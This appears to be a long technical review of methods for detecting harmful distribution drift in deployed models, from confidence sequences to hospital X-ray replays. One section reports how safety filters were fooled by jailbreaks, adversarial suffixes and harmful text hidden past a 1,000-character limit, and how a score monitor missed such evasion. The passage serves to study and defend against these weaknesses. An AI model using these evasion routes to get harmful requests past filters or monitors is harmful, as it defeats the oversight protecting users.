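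Betting also yields a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with one computed after each new case. Each possible value of an unknown average has a hypothetical gambler who bets against it, starting with 1 unit of money. Each interval contains the values whose gamblers have not yet reached 20 units. The gambler betting against the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so with at least 95% probability every interval contains the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is guaranteed to have 95% coverage only at a sample size chosen in advance.

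### Supervised risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to monitor a model's errors directly. The method is "supervised" because it needs the right answers, though these may arrive late. It has three steps:

1. Before release, the operator tests the model on labelled calibration cases and calculates an upper bound U on its original risk.
2. During use, the operator labels new cases and updates a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk, which is the average of the true risks from the first step to step t.
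3. The monitor raises an alarm if Lₜ > U + ε, where ε is the tolerated increase.

Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of 2,000 calibration cases, and the operator allows a 2.5% chance that U is too low. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1, gives

U = 0.05 + √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 2,000)) ≈ 0.08

With a tolerance of 0.02, the alarm line is at 0.10. A false alarm can occur only if U is too low or Lₜ is too high at some point. If each of these errors has a 2.5% chance of occurring, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee assumes bounded losses and independent cases, but the distribution may drift in any way.

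The alarm line in this example is twice the observed error rate, mainly because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the small variance of rare errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that do. An exact binomial bound, which applies when each answer is either right or wrong, would put U at about 0.06 and the alarm line at 0.08.

In experiments with distorted images, the method distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it digits that were blurred, moved within the frame or scribbled over. Only the moved digits consistently caused a harmful rise in errors, although they are arguably the easiest for a person to read. In a test with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently did. A two-sample test with enough images would detect all of these distortions.

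### The cost of averaging over all time

A running risk gives old cases the same weight as new ones. Suppose the model works at a risk of 0.05 for 900 steps and then jumps to 0.25. After k more steps the running risk is

(900 × 0.05 + k × 0.25) / (900 + k)

which reaches 0.10 only at k = 300. By then the model has made about 75 errors since the jump, instead of the usual 15. The lower bound crosses the line later still, because it allows for sampling error. If the jump comes after 9,000 steps, the running risk needs another 3,000 to reach the line. A temporary failure might end before the average reaches it.

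Monitoring the current risk instead may not remove the delay. A gambler with a constant stake of 2 loses nearly everything during 900 good steps and has to win it back. Timans and colleagues vary the stake according to an estimate of the risk and bet nothing while the estimate is below the limit. But if the estimate averages the whole history, the gambler places few or no bets for about 300 steps after the jump.

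Timans and colleagues therefore also use a sliding window, which drops older cases from the calculation. A window of 50 cases shortens the delay but makes false alarms more likely if those cases are misleading. Ville's inequality still applies if the window is used only to set the stakes, since each stake depends only on earlier cases. It no longer covers the whole monitoring period if the monitor also discards old losses from the gambler's wealth, because every restart creates another chance of a false alarm.

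Another remedy is to bring in a new gambler at every step, so that one always starts close to the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe this as starting a new test at each time point and raising an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the average wait for a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 1/0.05, or 20 steps. Shin and colleagues add up the gamblers' wealth or take the largest amount. Raising an alarm when the result reaches 1,000 guarantees an average wait of at least 1,000 steps for a false alarm.

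The gamblers' starting amounts must total at most 1 to keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%. For example, the gambler who joins at step j could start with 1/(j(j + 1)). Shin and colleagues note that the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The table applies these rules to the jump from 0.05 to 0.25, with a limit of 0.10 and a stake of 2, assuming wealth changes at its average rate.

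| Method | False alarm guarantee | Delay if the jump comes after 900 steps | Delay if it comes after 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True running risk reaches 0.10 | None | 300 | 3,000 |
| One gambler from the start, alarm at 20 | At most 5% ever | about 1,640 | about 16,000 |
| New gamblers with shrinking amounts, alarm at 20 | At most 5% ever | about 185 | about 235 |
| New gamblers with 1 unit each, alarm at 1,000 | Average wait of at least 1,000 steps | about 77 | about 77 |

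For a model in use for years, restarting the monitor therefore matters far more than fine-tuning its bounds. An operator who can tolerate an occasional false alarm gets the shortest detection delay by controlling the average time until a false alarm.

These calculations assume a known acceptable level. If the operator doesn't have one, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) proposes building one confidence sequence forwards from the first case and another backwards from the latest. The monitor raises an alarm if the two ever fail to overlap.

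### Monitoring without labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the first model's error on each input, so they don't need the correct answers that the error-based methods above require. The estimates can be poor as long as they usually rank large errors above small ones. The authors use labelled calibration data to choose a threshold, and flag a case as a likely large error when its estimate exceeds that threshold.

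During use, the monitor tracks the share of flagged cases. Its lower bound on the share of large errors is

Lₜ = share of new cases flagged − share of calibration cases flagged wrongly − margins for sampling error

The monitor raises an alarm if Lₜ exceeds a tolerance plus an upper bound on the original share of large errors. Suppose 5% of calibration cases had large errors, and the second model wrongly flagged another 1%. If it now flags 14% of new cases, then, ignoring sampling margins, at least 13% have large errors.

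This reasoning assumes that wrong flags have not become more common, meaning that the average probability of flagging a new case despite a small error never exceeds its value in the calibration data. If the new inputs only look difficult, wrong flags could rise from 1% to 9% and produce the same 14% without any increase in large errors. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held for about half of the shifts they tested. In the other half, the excess was often below one percentage point.

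Amoukou and colleagues also tested a more sensitive version that compares Lₜ with only the large errors flagged correctly during calibration. For each US state, they trained a model on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average estimated error detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

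In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) replace the second model with the deployed model's own uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability it gives to its preferred answer. They designed the method for models that keep adjusting their parameters during use. Their assumption is looser because it allows extra wrong flags if the monitor misses at least as many large errors. The uncertainty scores need not be accurate probabilities, but they must still separate likely errors from likely successes, so the monitor would fail if the model became confidently wrong.

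The earlier proof about concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged applies to both methods. The assumptions about wrong flags protect against false alarms, but they don't prevent the methods from missing this kind of drift.

### Monitoring with a few labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones. A second model supplies a substitute answer for every case, from which the monitor calculates an imputed loss. The estimated risk at each step is

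R̂ = η × (average imputed loss on unlabelled cases) + (average true loss on labelled cases) − η × (average imputed loss on labelled cases)

where η controls how much the estimate relies on the substitute answers. Suppose η is 1 and the substitute answers imply an error rate of 10% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases they imply 9%, but the true rate is 12%. The estimate is 10% + 12% − 9% = 13%.

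The two imputed terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor. The monitor averages the estimates over time and raises an alarm by the same rule as supervised risk monitoring, with the same kind of guarantee. The guarantee requires independent cases, bounded losses and labelled cases drawn from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, although Zhang and colleagues call it "assumption-free". A hospital that learns the outcome only for patients who return would violate the last condition if returning patients differ from the rest.

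Unlabelled cases reduce the noise in the estimate only if the imputed losses tend to rise and fall with the true ones. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases per step, the value of η that minimises the variance is

η = Cov(true loss, imputed loss) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(imputed loss))

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance. If the two losses are unrelated, η is zero and the estimate uses only the labels. A large η also has a cost, because the estimate can range from −η to 1 + η instead of from 0 to 1, and the bounds have to allow for the wider range. Zhang and colleagues calculate η from earlier steps only, since using the current data could bias the estimate.

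Their experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In the first experiment, they added increasing noise to photographs, and the true risk crossed the tolerated level at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 760, and supervised monitoring at about step 800. The label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the test. In the second experiment, they gave harder questions to Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, and the risk crossed the tolerated level at step 280. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 500, and supervised monitoring at about step 530.

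The unlabelled cases therefore shortened the delay by about 20% for the photographs and 12% for the language model. A stronger second model helped more. The average alarm came at step 450 when GPT-4.1 provided the substitute answers and η was adjusted during the test. The total error allowance was 25%, and a stricter one would lengthen the delays. The method still averages over all time, so a late jump remains a problem.

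### Weighted conformal test martingales

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines betting with an adjustment for covariate shift. It starts with the conformal test martingale, which is the wealth of a gambler who bets on how unusual each new labelled case will be. A score, such as the size of the prediction error, measures how unusual a case is. If three of 99 reference cases have larger errors than the new one, its conformal p-value is between 0.03 and 0.04. While the distribution stays the same, these p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and no betting strategy makes money on average. If small p-values become common, betting on them makes the wealth grow.

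The standard version raises an alarm even over harmless shifts. Prinster and colleagues therefore give each reference case a weight proportional to

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

so that the reference data resemble the new mix of inputs. If the hospital's patients become younger, for example, earlier young patients count for more. The weights come from a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. If they are correct and P(Y|X) has not changed, the p-values are again evenly spread. An alarm then points to concept drift or to a covariate shift too large for the weights to correct.

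In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a covariate shift that made the original prediction intervals contain the right answer more often. The standard method still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. They also compared detection delays under concept drift with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's error-based tests. The "restarting" columns show versions that look for a recent change.

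| Data | Weighted conformal | Error-based | Weighted conformal, restarting | Error-based, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The weighted method was more than three times as fast without restarting, but the difference largely disappeared on two of the three datasets when both methods restarted. This suggests that much of the original advantage came from how the tests treated old data.

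The false alarm guarantee depends on correct weights, and Prinster and colleagues have since added a condition missing from their original theorem. The condition is that the next case may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. They gave a counterexample to the original theorem and explained that the condition holds in the covariate-shift setting they tested, so the experimental results are still valid.

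Podkopaev and Ramdas object more broadly that standard conformal tests measure change rather than harm. In their simulations, a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one produced similar readings. Weighting removes some harmless alarms, but the gambler can also bet on unusually large p-values, so a change in P(Y|X) that makes errors smaller could still trigger an alarm.

To help diagnose an alarm, Prinster and colleagues run a second conformal test on the inputs alone. They attribute the alarm to concept drift if only the weighted test raises it, and to an extreme covariate shift if both tests do, although the two kinds of drift can occur together, as they did with COVID-19.

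## Laboratory experiments with drift made on purpose

A proof can show which changes a test can detect, but not how many inputs the test needs with real images or customer records. To find out, researchers change data in a known way at a known point and count the alarms. Because they know when the drift began, they can tell a late alarm from a false one.

### Shifts in small images

Later experiments followed a design that Rabanser and colleagues used in 2018. They took two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle). They left the reference images alone and altered 10%, 50% or all of the new ones. They covered some images in random noise, and rotated, moved or enlarged others. In further tests they removed images of one class, or made "adversarial" changes, slight alterations to the pixels calculated to make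 a classifier err. Each method received between 10 and 10,000 new images. The table gives the share of shifts detected at a 5% significance level, averaged over all the shifts.

| What the test compared | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier's probabilities (KS) | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels (KS) | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The classifier's chosen answers (chi-squared) | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
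| Images compressed by an untrained network (MMD) | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Accuracy of a second classifier at telling old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier's probabilities gave the best results overall. Rabanser and colleagues offer no formal reason for this. The theory behind the method covers only label shift, and most of the shifts they tested were of other kinds. Part of the explanation may be that ten probabilities need a milder Bonferroni correction than the 784 pixels of a digit, so the p-value threshold for each test is 0.005 instead of 0.00006. A classifier also learns to respond to differences between classes, so its outputs tend to change when something relevant to its task changes.

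The adversarial images fit this explanation because their pixels are barely changed, but the changes are designed to alter the classifier's answer. With 1,000 images, the test on probabilities detected 83% of the adversarial shifts. When Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2026, their KS tests on pixels detected none of the adversarial shifts in CIFAR-10. Their results for three of the original methods differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They did not repeat the test on probabilities, so only the original experiment supports its first-place ranking.

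The averages also depend on which shifts the researchers chose. With 10,000 images, the test on probabilities detected the largest rotations and movements every time, but it detected the faintest noise 10% of the time, little more than the false alarm rate. It detected the removal of one class 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In one experiment, the reference photographs showed 100 objects from one side and the new photographs showed them from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier remained as accurate as before.

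Even the unaltered MNIST digits triggered an alarm, although the training and test sets are nominally random samples of the same digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and upright. Data that researchers assume to be stable can therefore already contain drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) recommends shuffling real data before adding drift, so that drift begins only where the researchers choose. But shuffling also removes the daily and seasonal patterns that a monitor has to handle in use.

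### Drift injected into a retailer's data

Pullu and colleagues also tested drift detection on a much larger scale at Trendyol, the Turkish online retailer where most of them work. They used a table of about 137.5 million rows from the company's recommendation system. The table contained no record of outcomes, so they invented a label. At first, the label followed a rule based on image similarity, which marked 22% of rows as positive. From 60% of the way through the table, a rule based on text similarity, which marks 45% of rows as positive, began to replace it. The other columns stayed the same, so this was concept drift with a known onset. The monitors could detect it because they also received the labels.

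The researchers divided the table into 50 blocks of about 2.75 million rows and compared each block with a fixed reference sample. In a fully affected block, the drift changed about 26% of the labels in the strong version of the experiment and about 1.4% in the weak version.

Pullu and colleagues approximated the kernel with 200 random functions because an exact MMD calculation on whole blocks would take far too long. Computing time for the approximation grows in proportion to the number of rows, and each block took less than three seconds. In the strong version, this method detected 80% of the affected blocks and raised alarms on 3% of the others, averaged over sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. It detected none of the affected blocks in the weak version.

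The KS test raised an alarm on every block, including those before the drift. Pullu and colleagues traced the problem to two columns of identifiers, one with about 5.9 million distinct values. To save time, they had given the KS test only the first 10,000 rows of the reference table and the first 20,000 of each block, and these contained different identifiers. The resulting gap between the distributions was about 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the drifting label. The researchers did not rerun the test with random samples or without the identifiers, so it is unclear whether either change would have fixed the problem.

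Even the better results are imprecise, because each scenario ran only once. MMD detected 20 of the 21 blocks affected by strong, sudden drift, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 77% to 99%. Its threshold came from 29 unaffected blocks that also count towards the reported false alarm rate. The one false alarm in each strong scenario probably came from a block where every test reacted. Pullu and colleagues attribute that reaction to the daily pattern of shopping traffic. If so, the monitor had detected a real change rather than an injected one. The new rule raised the share of positive labels, so counting positive labels could also have revealed the drift.

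### False alarms over 30 simulated days

Singh studied false alarms using census records of about 30,000 people with 14 features each. On each of 30 simulated days, he drew a batch at random from the same distribution as the reference data, so every alarm was false. He compared PSI, KS, MMD, adversarial validation and the least-squares density difference (LSDD), which directly estimates the difference between two distributions.

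With batches of 50, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With batches of 100 it did so on 29 days, with 150 on about 12, and with 200 on fewer than two. With batches of 300 or more it raised none. The formula given earlier explains the first result. If a single feature with ten bins exceeds the 0.2 limit in 35% of batches, at least one of 14 features will do so almost every day. But for batches of 100, the same calculation predicts an alarm on only about one day in five. Rare values could explain the difference, because nearly empty bins inflate PSI and census records contain many unusual answers. Singh does not report which features caused the alarms.

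KS, MMD and LSDD averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size. In Singh's tables, their false alarm counts are identical with and without the Bonferroni correction at all ten batch sizes, although he writes that the correction substantially reduced them. He also writes that it made the methods somewhat less sensitive, but his table of detection rates contains no corrected results.

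The correction may already have been active in the "standard" runs. Fourteen independent KS tests a day, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would raise an alarm on about 15 of 30 days, but Singh recorded an average of at most 0.4. He also gives the corrected limit as about 0.007, whereas 0.05/14 is 0.0036. These problems do not affect the PSI results, because PSI used a fixed limit.

To test whether the monitors caught real drift, Singh gradually raised people's ages in the data by up to 20 years and tested batches of 200. At the largest shift, KS raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift and PSI on 84%, but MMD never did. MMD compared all 14 features at once with a default kernel, so a change in age alone may have had too little effect on the result.

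### Monitoring the scores of safety filters

An operator can also apply these tests to the scores that a safety filter gives to users' prompts. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this with four filters. Two were small classifiers with 86 million parameters each, called DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two were large language models, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 examples of one of these shifts:

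- paraphrases of harmful requests
- harmful requests in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore
- harmful passages inside long, harmless texts
- known jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful requests with a computer-generated suffix meant to fool a filter

A KS test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams without a shift, then ran every combination of filter, shift and window size 20 times, for a total of 800 runs. A run counted as a success only if the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm.

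By this standard, the monitor succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. It eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. With a window of 100, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts. Averaged over both windows, the delay ranged from about 24 prompts for DeBERTa with known jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard with Singlish.

These results do not show that the monitor can detect a failing filter. The first 500 prompts were harmless and most of the rest were harmful, so even a filter that worked perfectly would give the later prompts higher scores and trigger an alarm. Leong acknowledges that the experiment tests whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

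In a smaller test that came closer to a real failure, Leong used 22 harmful requests with suffixes that had made DeBERTa classify them as safe. Most of their scores resembled those of harmless prompts, and the monitor on DeBERTa missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs.

Some of the shifts also differed from what their names suggest. The filters processed only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, so they missed the harmful passage in 200 of the 300 long texts. Between 14% and 20% of a sample of the paraphrases were refusals by the model Leong used to write them. Harmless filler or the wording of a refusal may therefore have triggered any alarms in these runs.

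The false alarm rate depended heavily on the choice of reference data. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts with code, creative writing and longer conversations, all harmless, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Before the test, Leong had removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing, so unfiltered traffic would probably differ even more from the reference data.

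### Why the recalibration often failed

Leong also tried to recalibrate the filters after an alarm. For each prompt, a recalibrated filter gives a set of possible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. The filter abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. Like Prinster and colleagues, Leong used a second classifier to weight old examples by their resemblance to the new ones.

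For three of the four filters, the second classifier separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It had 768 to 4,096 numbers describing each prompt but only a few hundred prompts to learn from, so it could find some combination of numbers that fitted every case. It therefore classed every old prompt as unlike the new ones, and they all received the same minimum weight, which has almost the same effect as using no weights. When paraphrases arrived, the share of Llama Guard's sets that contained the right label fell from 89% to 17.5%, and recalibration raised it only to 19%.

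A control experiment with Text-Moderation supports this explanation. Leong randomly split examples from a single source into "old" and "new". The second classifier was 94% accurate on its training examples but barely better than chance on others.

Compressing each prompt's representation to 32 numbers made perfect separation harder. With known jailbreaks, the share of Llama Guard's sets that contained the right label then rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. But a set that contains both "harmful" and "harmless" always includes the right label and is therefore uninformative, and Leong did not measure how often such sets occurred. The old examples were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so even perfect weights could not have shown how the filter scores harmful prompts.

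### Changes in the model that a filter reads

Some safety classifiers read a language model's embeddings instead of the text, so an update to the model can disrupt them even if users keep sending the same prompts. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a workshop paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that very small changes are enough. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of small Qwen models. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Its average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had confidence above 0.8. A monitor that tracked only confidence could easily have missed the failure.

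No language model changed in this experiment. Sahoo and colleagues altered the test embeddings themselves by adding random noise, adding a fixed offset or rotating them. They describe noise of size 0.02 as turning an embedding by about 1 degree, but their formula adds that noise separately in each of 896 dimensions. The total has a typical length of

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

while the embedding itself has a length of 1. The noise therefore turns it by about 31 degrees, which is a large change.

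A fixed offset of 0.02 turns an embedding by only about 1 degree. It shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by almost the same amount, so the ranking of comments, and therefore the ROC-AUC, should hardly change. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that the ROC-AUC falls to around 50% at the largest setting of all three methods. Their formulas do not explain this result for the offset. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently, and list the typical size of a real change as an open question.

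Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained classifiers on the internal activations of four models and applied them unchanged to two updated successors of each. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the ROC-AUC changed by only −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points. These real updates left most of the separation between the classes intact, whereas random noise pushes every embedding in a different direction and blurs the classes together.

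A classifier used as a filter can fail even when it still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones as well as before, because the filter also depends on a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and left them unchanged through 16 public model updates. The ROC-AUC changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. But the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests, rising from 1% to 15% in the worst case. In one test the share fell by half or more, which made the filter more permissive than intended.

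An operator can find this fault without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many the filter flags. In all nine tests of the first phase, Shire and Kim restored the intended flag rate by using such prompts to reset the filter's threshold.

### Monitors for particular kinds of harm

A measure of overall change can miss a rise in one kind of harm. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used several monitors on a classifier of toxic comments. One compared the text as a whole, using short sequences of characters. Others tracked attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, the toxicity it predicted, and the share of all comments that were toxic but that the classifier missed. Any one of the monitors could trigger retraining.

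The first test compared newer comments from news sites with older ones. The drift was real, but the researchers controlled the mix of comments, with toxic ones making up half of the newer sample. The measure of overall change reached 0.08, far below its trigger of 0.30. The share of comments attacking someone's identity rose by 3.3 percentage points and the share of missed toxic comments by 1.2 points, both above their triggers of 0.5 points.

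The second test used DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to expose weaknesses in classifiers like this one. The measure of overall change reached 0.28, still just below its trigger level, while the share of toxic comments that the classifier missed rose by 13 percentage points.

These results depend on the triggers, which Xin and colleagues chose by hand. A trigger of 0.25 for overall change would have caught the second shift. Xin and colleagues ran no test without drift, so the false alarm rate is unknown. But a trigger of 0.5 points is low. If 6.5% of comments are toxic but missed, chance alone produces a rise of more than 0.5 points between two samples of 6,500 comments about 12% of the time.

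The monitors for identity attacks and missed harm also relied on human labels. An operator who has such labels can measure the classifier's errors directly. Xin and colleagues suggest replacing the labels in live use with delayed reviews or disagreement between models, but did not test either substitute.

After the alarms, the researchers retrained the classifier on 800 labelled comments, chosen mainly because it was likely to misclassify them. On DynaHate, the share of toxic comments it caught rose from 71% to 85%. Retraining on a random selection balanced between toxic and harmless comments raised the share to 82%.

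Random selection appears to miss fewer toxic comments as a share of all comments, but those figures are inconsistent. In the news-site test, half of the sample was toxic and random selection caught 85% of the toxic comments, so it must have missed about 7.5% of the total, but Xin and colleagues list 5.0%.

### The frequency of real drift

Experiments on drift detection almost always use synthetic data, according to *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026), because researchers can judge an alarm only if they know exactly when the drift began. Controlling the change also lets them attribute the alarm to a cause, as long as nothing else changed. But researchers also choose how often drift occurs, so these experiments don't provide the real frequency, which an operator needs to interpret an alarm.

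Suppose a monitor checks a service once a week, detects 90% of harmful shifts and raises a false alarm in 5% of the weeks without one. If a harmful shift occurs in one week out of five, 82% of the alarms are genuine, compared with only 27% if one occurs in one week out of 50. Laboratory experiments can estimate the detection and false alarm rates, but not how often harmful shifts occur in a particular hospital or chatbot.

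These experiments also measure harm only as model errors. A misread digit in a test set harms no one, and a harmful request that passes a filter causes harm only if the chatbot answers it and someone acts on the answer.

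## Replays of recorded hospital images and chatbot traffic

A replay runs dated records through a model and its monitor in their original order, giving the monitor only the data it would have had on each day. The researchers also have the outcomes, such as radiologists' reports, so they can check afterwards whether an alarm coincided with a loss of accuracy. They can therefore use replays to study naturally occurring drift. However, each event happened only once, and its exact starting date is usually unknown.

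### Chest X-rays before and after COVID-19

Kore and colleagues replayed X-rays taken from 78,542 patients between January 2016 and December 2020. They used 10,000 X-rays from the first half of 2016 to adapt a ready-made classifier to the hospitals, and a program to extract labels for 14 conditions from radiologists' reports. They started with 527,887 images but dropped side views, images with incomplete records and those from rarely used machines. This made the data cleaner but removed some possible sources of drift, such as an unfamiliar scanner.

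The researchers tried three monitors, all based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The first compared the images, which an autoencoder had compressed to 512 numbers each. The second compared the classifier's 14 output scores, and the third compared both sets joined together. For the COVID-19 replay, each comparison used 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between them. Fewer people came to hospital early in the pandemic, so the researchers lengthened some periods until they had enough images.

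The classifier's ROC-AUC, averaged over the 14 conditions, barely changed during the first wave. The combined monitor detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each after a delay. The second detection makes sense because the monitor compared each period with a fairly recent one, so a return to the usual mix of patients was also a change.

This alarm appears to have flagged a harmless shift, but the accuracy figures are not enough to confirm that. On average, the classifier still ranked X-rays about as well as before for the 14 conditions. COVID-19 was not one of them, so the average does not measure how the classifier handled patients with the new disease.

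Kore and colleagues also deliberately changed the mix of patients to see how many images the monitor needed. For a "40% increase" in men, they drew 60% of the new sample as usual and filled the rest with men. If half of the patients are men, this raises their share to 70%. The combined monitor detected that change with 4,000 images in each sample, but with 500 it did not detect even a 50% increase. Since 500 images had been enough to detect the change during COVID-19, this suggests that the pandemic changed the X-rays much more than a large increase in the proportion of men would.

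Increases in some patient groups were easier to detect than in others. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, raising their share of the sample from 6% to about 11%. For patients aged 65 or over, an alarm required an extra 30%, which raised their share from 62% to about 73%. Rarity does not explain the difference, because an increase in inpatients (57% of the total) was easier to detect than an increase in outpatients (19%). Kore and colleagues could not find the cause, and they warn that such a monitor may overlook changes that affect particular groups.

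### Why averages hide changes in single diseases

An average over 14 conditions changes little when the model fails on one of them. If the ROC-AUC for pneumonia falls from 0.85 to 0.71, the average falls by only 0.01, and small improvements on the other conditions can cancel that. False positives can also rise while ROC-AUC stays steady, as they did with Shire and Kim's safety filters.

When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for individual conditions changed more. However, when every condition is tracked separately, the scores for rare conditions fluctuate by chance because they are based on few cases.

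Labelled samples can also mislead if their composition is fixed. Kore and colleagues give the example of a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. Suppose the model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women, so its error rate is 9.2% both in the sample and across the hospital. If the hospital's proportions of men and women then reverse, the error rate across the hospital rises to 18.8%, but the rate in the sample stays at 9.2%. A drift monitor could alert the staff that the sample no longer represents their patients.

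### Combining many signals in one score

A hospital that monitors age, sex, scanner settings, image appearance and model outputs separately will have dozens of charts to interpret. *CheXstray* combines them into a single "concordance" score, which falls as new data become less like the reference data. The researchers adapted a classifier of ten findings to X-rays from a Spanish hospital, used images from 2013 as reference data and replayed those from 2014. The score takes five steps:

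1. Collect the scans from the past 30 days, and repeat this every day.
2. For each scan, record the metadata (such as the patient's age, the angle of view and the exposure), an autoencoder's summary of the image, and the classifier's output scores.
3. Compare each feature with the reference data, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap for numbers and a chi-squared statistic for categories.
4. Subtract the statistic's usual value and divide by its usual variation, so that all features are on the same scale.
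5. Multiply each result by a weight and add them up, reversing the sign.

In symbols,

score = −Σᵢ wᵢ (dᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

where dᵢ is the difference for feature i, and mᵢ and sᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over windows of reference data. The weight wᵢ is the size of the correlation between that difference and the classifier's measured accuracy. Suppose the angle of view has a weight of 0.8 and the scanner's manufacturer a weight of 0.1. A change of two standard deviations in the angle lowers the score by 1.6, while a change of four in the manufacturer lowers it by only 0.4.

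Setting the weights requires examples of poor accuracy, which good reference data do not contain, so the researchers added cases that were difficult for the classifier. In their first test, they also replaced the images from June 2014 onwards with difficult cases. The weighted score tracked the decline in accuracy, whereas an unweighted score hardly distinguished mild from severe deterioration. This test favoured the weighted score, because the researchers had set the weights using the same kind of change.

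A test with side views was more independent. The classifier was trained only on frontal images, and when side views entered the stream, its ROC-AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85 and the concordance score fell to about −4. With side views alone, they were about 0.75 and −8. When the researchers added X-rays of children in another test, the concordance score fell much more sharply than the classifier's accuracy on pneumonia. They consider such an alarm justified because hospitals should not use a model on patients it has not been validated for.

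All of these changes were artificial. In the unaltered records from 2014, neither the accuracy nor the score fell visibly, so the replay contained no real drift to detect.

*CheXstray* also assumes that the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct output stays fixed. The paper's example is a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a COVID-19 patient will die. As treatment improves, the same image implies a lower risk, but the score cannot detect this change if the images and metadata stay the same. The score compares one feature at a time, so it would also miss a fault that attached patients' ages to the wrong images.

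### A longer replay at Massachusetts General Hospital

Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, tested a revised version on real drift by replaying all 90,581 chest X-ray studies taken at Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. The new version uses a ready-made image model, so a hospital does not have to train its own autoencoder. Its score rises, rather than falls, as the data become less familiar, and a score of 10 triggers an alarm.

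The score began to climb in mid-March 2020 and stayed high until the end of the records. Merkow and colleagues dated the start of the drift to 10 March, when Massachusetts declared a state of emergency. By that definition, the monitor raised no false alarms in 234 earlier windows and missed 27 of 479 later ones. When they moved the start 30 days later, the monitor missed none but raised three false alarms. Both sets of counts can be right only if the score first crossed the alarm threshold 27 days after the declaration, when the hospital already knew about the pandemic.

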